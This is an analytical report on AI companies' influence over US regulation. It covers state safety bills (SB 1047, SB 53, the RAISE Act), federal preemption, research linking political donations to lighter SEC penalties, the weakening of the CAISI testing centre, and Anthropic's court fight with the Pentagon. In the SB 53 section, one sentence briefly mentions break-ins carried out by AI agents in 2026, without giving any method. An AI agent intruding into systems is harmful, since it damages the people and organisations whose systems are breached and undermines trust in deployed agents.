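Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have covered AI models that cost at least $100 million and used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It would also have applied to anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying such a model. Developers would have had to file safety plans with the state attorney general and be able to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

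OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned publicly against it. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules. But Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill.

Anthropic had the most visible effect on the bill's text. In July its policy staff wrote to Wiener offering support if he dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. Wiener made most of these changes in August, and his office publicly credited Anthropic's proposals. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. These events show that Anthropic influenced the draft and made the bill weaker, although critics accuse the company of wanting strict rules.

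Legislators passed SB 1047 overwhelmingly (Michigan Public, 2024), but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) argues that a law aimed only at the costliest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that a state must control how companies develop dangerous systems because it cannot enforce limits on users afterwards.

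Twelve days before the veto, Newsom told Benioff on stage at a Salesforce conference that he worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers. Andreessen Horowitz had been making the same argument, but so had many people outside AI companies, including academics and several California Democrats in Congress, such as Nancy Pelosi. AI leaders plausibly influenced the veto, and what Newsom did a year later makes that more plausible.

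### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise him on frontier AI, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. She also ran World Labs, an AI start-up that Andreessen Horowitz had helped to fund. Despite these ties, the group's June 2025 report favoured disclosure by developers, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

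Wiener's second bill, SB 53, included most of this, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits in the last weeks of the session.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in early September and noted that the bill would require what the company and several rivals already did. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to federal or European arrangements. The final text partly met this request by letting a state agency accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. OpenAI's letter plausibly contributed to this, although legislators often add such clauses to avoid conflicts with federal law.

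SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047 and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom therefore accepted in 2025 the feature he had given as his main reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. SB 53 left out the provisions that industry had fought hardest, such as the shutdown requirement and liability for harm. His veto message probably did not give his whole reasoning, and the burden on companies seems to have mattered more to him than the message suggests. He could have worried about that burden without a call from any executive, because AI companies pay a lot of tax in California.

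SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026. Nobody knows whether those audits would have given earlier warning of that year's break-ins by AI agents, but the possible loss of that warning is the most specific harm anyone could attribute to the veto.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the June version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

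Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, criticized the bill, saying it would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Anthropic did not endorse it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thought it too broad and worried that small companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Alex Bores, the bill's co-author, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Leading the Future began its campaign against him that autumn, while Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the bill.

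In December Hochul sent legislators a redraft that borrowed heavily from SB 53. She signed the bill that month after they agreed to amend it along those lines. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
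| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut its maximum fines by 90 per cent and removed its ban on risky releases. But AI leaders who sought lighter rules did not get everything they wanted. The law still gives developers much less time than California's to report most incidents. The amendments also created an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to supervise large developers, which was not in the June version.

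AI leaders could plausibly have influenced the amendments. The amended law resembles California's, which Anthropic had endorsed and OpenAI had asked the state to harmonise with federal rules. Both companies welcomed the amended version. But Hochul had her own reason for copying California, which was to spare companies two different sets of rules. No public record shows which executives, if any, she spoke to about the redraft.

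### The federal drive to override state laws

Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and others wanted Congress to decide AI regulation for every state. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* that the ban was too blunt and proposed a national transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again in November. That attempt also failed.

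Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, which Sacks had pushed for, bypassed Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main tools. The order required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

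The attorney general's memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, repeats Trump's argument that 50 sets of state rules are hardest on start-ups. But the task force cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Commerce Department must first identify the law, the Justice Department must then sue, and a court must agree to block it, as Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains.

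The one case that tested this began on 9 April 2026, when Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act, which required developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination by algorithms. The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge two weeks later, arguing that the law compelled discrimination by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). This appears to have been the department's first attempt to have a state AI law struck down since the order, as Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) notes. Colorado's was the only state law the order had named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

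On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued and before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mostly on giving notice to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have led the legislature to act sooner, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, the state had already delayed it once, and efforts to amend it again were under way before xAI sued.

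The administration's other steps have not yet overridden any state laws. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law implicitly displaces laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Trump had dismissed the commission's Democratic members the year before. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

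Congress has since moved towards proposals that would give states and regulators more power:

- In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a House draft that would override some state laws for three years. It would also put existing federal programmes into statute, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group told reporters for Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
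- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and Trahan, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with two of the three.
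- On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary that called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive.

AI leaders' influence on the December preemption order is plausible because Sacks and several companies had long pressed for it, though Trump already agreed with them. The claim that they have freed the industry from state law is unsupported. A year after the order, Congress had passed no preemption statute, and SB 53 remained in force. The election may have done more than any AI executive to shape the kind of preemption Congress considers next.

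### Do donations buy lighter penalties?

A strict law matters less if the people who break it can avoid punishment. The best research on this question concerns accounting fraud and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has a long public record of penalties. Maria Correia's *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (2014) found that companies with long-standing political connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid smaller penalties when they did. The link was strongest for donations to politicians with strong ties to the SEC.

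The politically connected companies in Correia's study might have behaved better or hired better lawyers. Fulmer, Knill and Yu (2023), in *Negation of Sanctions*, studied individuals, which let them control for more of these differences. They read more than 2,400 SEC releases and found 522 executives at 225 companies whom the agency had accused of fraud between 1999 and 2013. For each executive, they added up the yearly donations that the executive and the company's PAC made during the fraud. They then compared penalties while holding constant the type of fraud, the damage and its duration, the executive's job and age, the company's size and the year of settlement.

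Each additional $10,000 a year in donations went with:

- a fine smaller by 1.88 per cent of the executive's annual pay, or about $60,000
- a ban on serving as an officer or director that was 53 days shorter
- a chance of criminal investigation about 2.7 per cent lower
- 97 fewer days of probation and 89 fewer days in prison

The saving on fines is small compared with the average fine of $5.7 million, but the difference in prison time is large compared with the average of 224 days across all 522 executives.

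Fulmer and colleagues also tested two innocent explanations, that officials go easier on executives who had otherwise served shareholders well, or on companies with a good record of compliance. Neither fully accounted for the gap. They found the same pattern in a further test based on a 2002 law that changed the rules on political donations. They suggest two ways donations could help donors without any official doing a favour. Donors' cases took longer to resolve, and slow cases often end in weaker penalties. Donations were also associated with tighter budgets at the enforcement agencies, which depend on Congress for their money.

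The link may still not be causal. A rich executive can afford both donations and an excellent defence lawyer, and the study controls for the company's size but not for the executive's personal wealth. The sample contains only people the SEC had already accused, so if donations help some offenders escape notice, the donors left in the sample are unrepresentative. The results also come mostly from PAC money, so they are limited evidence about personal giving.

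*Are CEO Political Donations Linked to the Risk of SEC Enforcement Actions?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises research by Wenjiao Cao, James Naughton, Rafael Rogo and Ray Zhang on chief executives' personal donations. Chief executives gave 88.9 per cent more in years when, as the SEC later established, their company had misreported its accounts. The increase began in the first year of misconduct and went mainly to candidates for the House, who need money more often because they face election every two years. Donations to presidential candidates and PACs did not detectably rise.

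The pattern also grew stronger after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, which put them at personal legal risk. Among companies that the SEC pursued, chief executives who gave more were less likely to be sued themselves. Cao and colleagues conclude that chief executives buy influence when they need it.

Cao and colleagues' evidence on timing is good, because an executive who was just interested in politics would donate steadily. But inflated accounts also tend to raise share prices and bonuses, so a chief executive may have more money to donate in those years. The researchers can only date misconduct that the SEC caught, so their data leave out any executive whose donations kept the SEC from catching them.

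Lighter penalties may also result from a shared political leaning between the enforcement attorney and the defendant, without any purchase of influence. *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* (Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura, 2026) collected data on the careers and politics of 4,500 SEC attorneys and found that Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one. The attorney supervising a case explained 18 to 28 per cent of the variation in fines, while the SEC's chair and regional office together explained 6 to 9 per cent. Penalties were on average $10.7 million higher when the attorney and the defendant leaned towards different parties.

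Donations reveal a defendant's party, so some apparent rewards for giving may be sympathy based on shared politics. The findings of Chen and colleagues also suggest that a politician would have trouble helping a donor through the agency's leadership alone, though delay and budget cuts would still work.

Applying these findings to AI requires caution, because the donors in these studies typically gave tens of thousands of dollars while Brockman gave tens of millions, and because fraud is easier to define than an unsafe model. The timing test is the most useful part for AI, because outsiders could repeat it by checking whether an AI leader's donations jump when an investigation begins.

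### Federal cases against AI companies

The public record of federal cases against AI companies and their leaders since January 2025 is mixed.

| Case | What happened | Known part played by an AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department suit accusing SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees | Dropped, February 2025 | Musk was leading DOGE |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) monopoly suit against Meta | Went to trial in April 2025; FTC lost in November and appealed | Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied Trump for a settlement |
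| Safety investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software | Opened in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars | Musk had left government in May |
| FTC order against Rytr, an AI writing service | Set aside, December 2025 | Sacks helped write the plan the FTC cited |
| Commerce Department directive restricting Anthropic's models | Imposed and lifted in June 2026 | Anthropic satisfied the commerce secretary on security |
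| FTC inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | Continuing | Brockman had given $25 million to MAGA Inc. |

Meta's case is the best test in the table because Zuckerberg wanted something the FTC did not want to give. He had access and made his request, but the government still took Meta to court. However, the suit concerned social networks, and his requests may have carried more weight on AI, where Trump shared his views.

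The Rytr case is the most clearly documented. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of selling a tool that could write fake reviews. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the agency had to review past orders that burdened AI innovation, and it cited the plan when it cancelled the Rytr order. Sacks's influence is plausible, but Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, had voted against the case in 2024 and might have cancelled the order without the plan. Rytr is also a small company with no famous founder, so the reversal looks like a change of policy towards the industry rather than a favour to a donor.

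The SpaceX case left obvious room for favouritism, but the Justice Department was retreating from that type of discrimination claim generally, so Musk's influence on the decision is unproven. In Anthropic's case, the government acted abruptly. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, calls the directive unclear and reports that it effectively forced the company to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the directive within weeks, saying he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans.

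These six cases show no pattern of donors escaping enforcement, but this is weak reassurance because the table would not include investigations that agencies never opened.

### The testing centre and the White House

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, cannot punish anyone, so its value depends on trust in its findings. It began in 2023 as a Biden administration project, and the commerce secretary can rename, restaff or redirect it. In 2026 the centre lost much of its independence from political officials.

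Collin Burns, the centre's first director of the year, lasted less than a week. According to *The Washington Post*'s sources, as cited by Сизов, officials pushed him out in April because he had worked at Anthropic, which the administration was fighting at the time. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then.

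In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department.

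In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). They described an arrangement with no formal record, in addition to the planned transfer. The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In September 2025 it had published a critical assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so publication had been normal practice.

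Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, since it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Both effects could happen together, but outsiders would see a larger budget in public documents, while they would struggle to tell whether someone had softened an unpublished evaluation.

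The loss of independence is fairly well supported, since separate anonymous sources described it to two news organisations and the White House did not deny it. The claim that AI leaders caused it is unsupported. OpenAI had publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Burns lost his job because of a tie to an AI company, which suggests the administration was punishing a firm it disliked.

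The new arrangement makes influence easier. Kratsios, a former executive at Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, also co-chairs the president's science council. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from that council. Kratsios would therefore receive the testers' findings while helping to lead a panel whose members build or finance the AI systems the testers examine.

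### Rules that favour the largest developers

Most of the changes described so far weakened rules. Stigler originally worried that established companies would instead seek rules to keep newcomers out, and critics have accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of doing this.

In May 2023, Altman proposed to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable AI models, and critics began accusing OpenAI of trying to capture the regulation of its industry. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later made the same accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Altman replied to such critics that rules should apply only above a capability threshold and should leave start-ups and open-source developers alone.

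In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the spread of state laws. Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had backed, exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. Sacks made a similar charge in September 2026, when, according to Hallas, he described the alarm over AI as a ploy that served the major companies.

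The texts of the laws mostly support Amodei. SB 53 imposes few duties on developers with revenue below $500 million and almost none on those that train models below its computing threshold. The changes Anthropic requested to SB 1047 also reduced the bill's burden on all developers. Its approach to the two bills would therefore be a poor way to hinder small rivals.

Thresholds do not remove the problem for companies just above them. Suppose that writing safety plans, testing and reporting cost a developer of any size $5 million a year. That would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one that earned $10 billion. The larger company might also already be doing the work. Its advantage is small, though, and is unlikely to decide which companies survive in an industry where one training run can cost far more than $500 million.

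OpenAI's conduct also does not fit well with the accusation that it wanted licences as a barrier against rivals. In 2022, before Altman proposed licensing, the company privately urged European officials not to classify its general-purpose models as high-risk. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead, whereas a company seeking such a barrier would have kept asking for licences.

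The charge that AI rules keep out rivals is harder to dismiss for rules that are still proposals. Amodei's proposed agency and the Senate draft would both let the government stop a model's release. A three-month delay would do little harm to a company with several models on sale, but it could ruin a newcomer with only one. Whether either scheme kept rivals out would depend on how fast the reviewers worked and whether they charged fees.

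OpenAI made the clearest request to restrict a competitor in March 2025, when it told the White House that DeepSeek was controlled by the Chinese state and recommended that the United States and its allies consider banning models made in China. The security concern may be justified, but a ban would also remove some of American developers' cheapest competitors.

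## What limits executives: rivals, voters and government pressure

Rivals and government officials limit an AI leader's influence, and so do voters when they pay attention. Officials can threaten companies as well as listen to them. When a proposal would hurt another American AI company, that company's leaders usually fight it with their own money and access. OpenAI's request to ban Chinese models would instead have hurt foreign companies, which have little say in Washington.

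### Rivalry between AI leaders

The table shows where prominent AI leaders stood on four questions, and what had come of each by early December 2026.

| Question | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should federal law override state AI laws? | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman | Amodei, unless adequate federal rules replace them | No statute, so state laws stand |
| Should a new body oversee advanced models? | Amodei, Hassabis | Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang | A voluntary accord |
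| Should Nvidia sell advanced chips to China? | Huang | Amodei | H200 sales allowed, with conditions |
| Should government speed up permits and power for data centres? | Leaders on both sides of the other questions | No prominent AI leader | Federal help, but defeats in local votes |

When AI leaders push Congress in opposite directions, Congress usually does nothing, which favors the side that prefers existing law. Deadlock over preemption has kept state AI laws in force, which suits Amodei, while disagreement over creating a federal AI regulator has prevented one, which suits Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang.

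The president can decide on chip exports without Congress, so disagreement over them does not produce deadlock. In April 2025 Anthropic urged the Commerce Department to keep and tighten a Biden-era rule that limited chip sales to most countries. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling, and the administration dropped the rule two weeks later.

That autumn Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, backed a bill that would have made chip makers serve American buyers before selling to China. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December. But the export rule of January 2026 required exporters to show that their sales would not leave American buyers short of chips, which was much of what the bill's supporters wanted. The supporters plausibly influenced that condition, although officials could have thought of it themselves. Amodei, who wanted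 the sales stopped altogether, had much less success. He compared them that month to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but the rule stayed in place.

AI leaders who disagree about safety mostly agree about electricity, permits and tax. In July 2025 Anthropic, which had just fought the proposed ban on state AI laws, published a plan for speeding up permits and power supplies for data centres. Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits the same month, and a new tax law let companies deduct the full cost of servers in the year they bought them. In October OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. More than 30 states already exempted data centre equipment from sales tax.

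No AI company gains by opposing such measures, so officials hear support for them from the whole industry and opposition mainly from residents, taxpayers' groups and other electricity customers. Companies also compete for government contracts, but every supplier benefits when agencies buy more AI, so none has much reason to ask the government to buy less. Rivalry does little to protect the public on these questions. Local voters, who rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, have been a stronger check than any rival executive.

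### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper examined when voters become a check on business. He compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands set rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Managers generally got the rules they wanted.

Culpepper's explanation depends on salience, or how much attention voters pay to an issue. Few voters care about takeover law, so a politician wins few votes by fighting managers over it. Legislators and journalists defer to the people who understand the subject, and governments let committees that include business representatives draft the rules. Once voters start to care, a politician can win votes by opposing business, and the managers' expertise and contacts help them less. He found that managers had more trouble over executive pay,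 which angers voters.

Culpepper also thought managers do better under informal rules, which companies write and police themselves, than when a legislature has to pass a law.

Public opinion on AI was unfavourable to the industry well before it affected elections. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Neither poll measured how much AI matters to people when they vote. In June 2026 AI still ranked 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's polling.

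Most of the industry's gains came in that quieter period. Legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53 in the last weeks of the session, and Trump cut the proposed review of new models from 90 days to 30 after a dispute that few voters would have followed. The main exception came in July 2025, when the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws after loud objections from governors and attorneys general of both parties. That also supports Culpepper's argument, since the objections had drawn attention to the ban.

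### The midterms as a test

By November 2026 voters were paying more attention to AI. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This result isn't directly comparable with Blue Rose's June poll, which ranked AI below 28 other issues, because Blue Rose asked people to choose among issues, while a voter in an exit poll can call every issue a major factor. The NBC question also included data centres, which many voters connect with their electricity bills.

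The election results are a poor test of how much AI mattered to voters, because the national swing to the Democrats can explain most of the industry's losses. Alliance for a Better Future, another pro-AI group, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported for wanting stricter rules also lost, which would be surprising if AI had decided these races.

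Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance attacked for his closeness to the industry, also lost his seat. A national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, but incumbents lose for many reasons, and this was one race.

The industry's behaviour is better evidence that AI mattered to voters, because it changed before the general election. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. It may have preferred safe seats anyway, but it had spent heavily on contested primaries earlier in the year.

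Government policy also changed when attention rose. Within two weeks in September, Trump went from dismissing fears of an AI catastrophe to signing the safety accord. Culpepper's argument about salience explains why the government had to respond, and his argument about formality helps explain why the response was so mild. The accord is informal, and Zuckerberg drafted it.

Voters' attention may also fade. After the election, Leading the Future declared that "2028 will show who actually cares". Between elections, when fewer voters are watching, officials will write much of the detail that decides how strict AI rules are, such as thresholds and audit standards.

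### Rent extraction

Stigler described companies that obtain favourable regulation from politicians. The economist and lawyer Fred McChesney pointed out in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) that politicians can also profit by leaving companies alone. In what he called rent extraction, a politician threatens to harm a company, then drops the threat when the company offers money or favours. One of his examples was a rule on used cars that Congress had told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write. Dealers gave generously to members of Congress, who vetoed the finished rule in 1982.

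Suppose an official threatens an AI company with a rule that would cost it $1 billion, and the company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance the official will impose it. The expected loss is $200 million, so the company gains from any deal that removes the threat for less. If the official drops the rule in return for $30 million in donations, the company is $170 million better off than it was under the threat, but $30 million worse off than if nobody had threatened it.

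A company might donate $30 million to escape a rule that officials sincerely wanted, or an official might threaten a rule only to get the donation. Public records would show the same thing in both cases, a donation followed by no rule. An investigator could tell them apart only by learning who moved first and whether the official ever meant to act. The difference matters little to the public, because if the rule would have prevented serious harm, people suffer that harm either way.

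The H20 chip licences followed part of this pattern. The government stopped Nvidia from selling the chips to China, then allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue. But the restriction had a real security purpose, and the money was meant for the government, not for the politicians themselves as in McChesney's account. Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. could have been insurance against threats, a bid for access or plain support. No public evidence shows that anyone had threatened OpenAI.

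### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Officials can also use threats to get something other than money. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the agreed facts of what followed. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

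That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, began exchanging emails and draft clauses on 4 December. For the first five weeks Michael still owned shares in xAI, an Anthropic competitor, though there is no evidence that they affected his position.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies from working with it. He said he might instead obtain Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated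 it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth accused the company and Amodei of "duplicity", announced the label, and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic had made a large gift to Public First Action that month, but neither man's post mentioned it.

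If the government had only bought elsewhere, as an ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms would, Anthropic would have lost at most its $200 million agreement. Under the full set of measures, the company expected to lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

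### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic in August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in September.

| | Lin, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | An older law on buying national security systems | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
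| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product to deny its use |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to the company | Had to come before the penalty | A later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Label and wider bans unlawful | Label stands |

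Both rulings can stand because they rest on different definitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing government work, and the label came within days of its refusal, which supports the appeals court. But the two restrictions had also been in place for years, and nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk until the quarrel became public, which supports Lin. In his memo justifying the label, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.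 On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here", an unlikely message to send to a company he suspected of sabotage. The refusal probably caused the break, and Anthropic's public criticism probably explains why the penalty went so far beyond ending a contract.

The appeals court also relied on the unpredictability of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But according to Lin, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If unpredictability is enough, a defense secretary could exclude any AI company. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have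 to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's order blocks the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse argued on 20 November that the court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

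### What the dispute means for oversight

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI in war, but they can't remove Amodei, and a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support has power that nobody elected it to hold. The appeals court majority thought that the president and the defense secretary must weigh such risks. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but she objected to punishing the one it had rejected.

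The punishment matters for oversight because officials learn about dangerous models largely from the people who build them. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the measures threatened to chill "professional debate" about the technology's risks. If a company can lose billions of dollars after its chief executive publicly calls a use unsafe, other executives have a reason to keep similar doubts to themselves. A government that punishes companies for such warnings may never hear of a risk, which can leave the public as badly protected as a captured government that ignores the risk because a company wants it to.

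Leaders who want lighter rules are exposed to the same government pressure. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts when the two fell out in June 2025, even though Musk had spent heavily on the election that returned Trump to office. This shared danger explains why others in the industry supported Anthropic in court. Although OpenAI took over the Pentagon work that Anthropic lost, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations filed another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

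The government also kept working with Anthropic. In April, while Hegseth was defending the label in court, White House officials were discussing the use of Mythos with Amodei, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it. Amodei signed Trump's safety accord four days after the appeals court ruled against his company. The company's position gave it an obvious reason to cooperate with the president, but no evidence shows that Amodei signed for that reason.

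### The FTC inquiry

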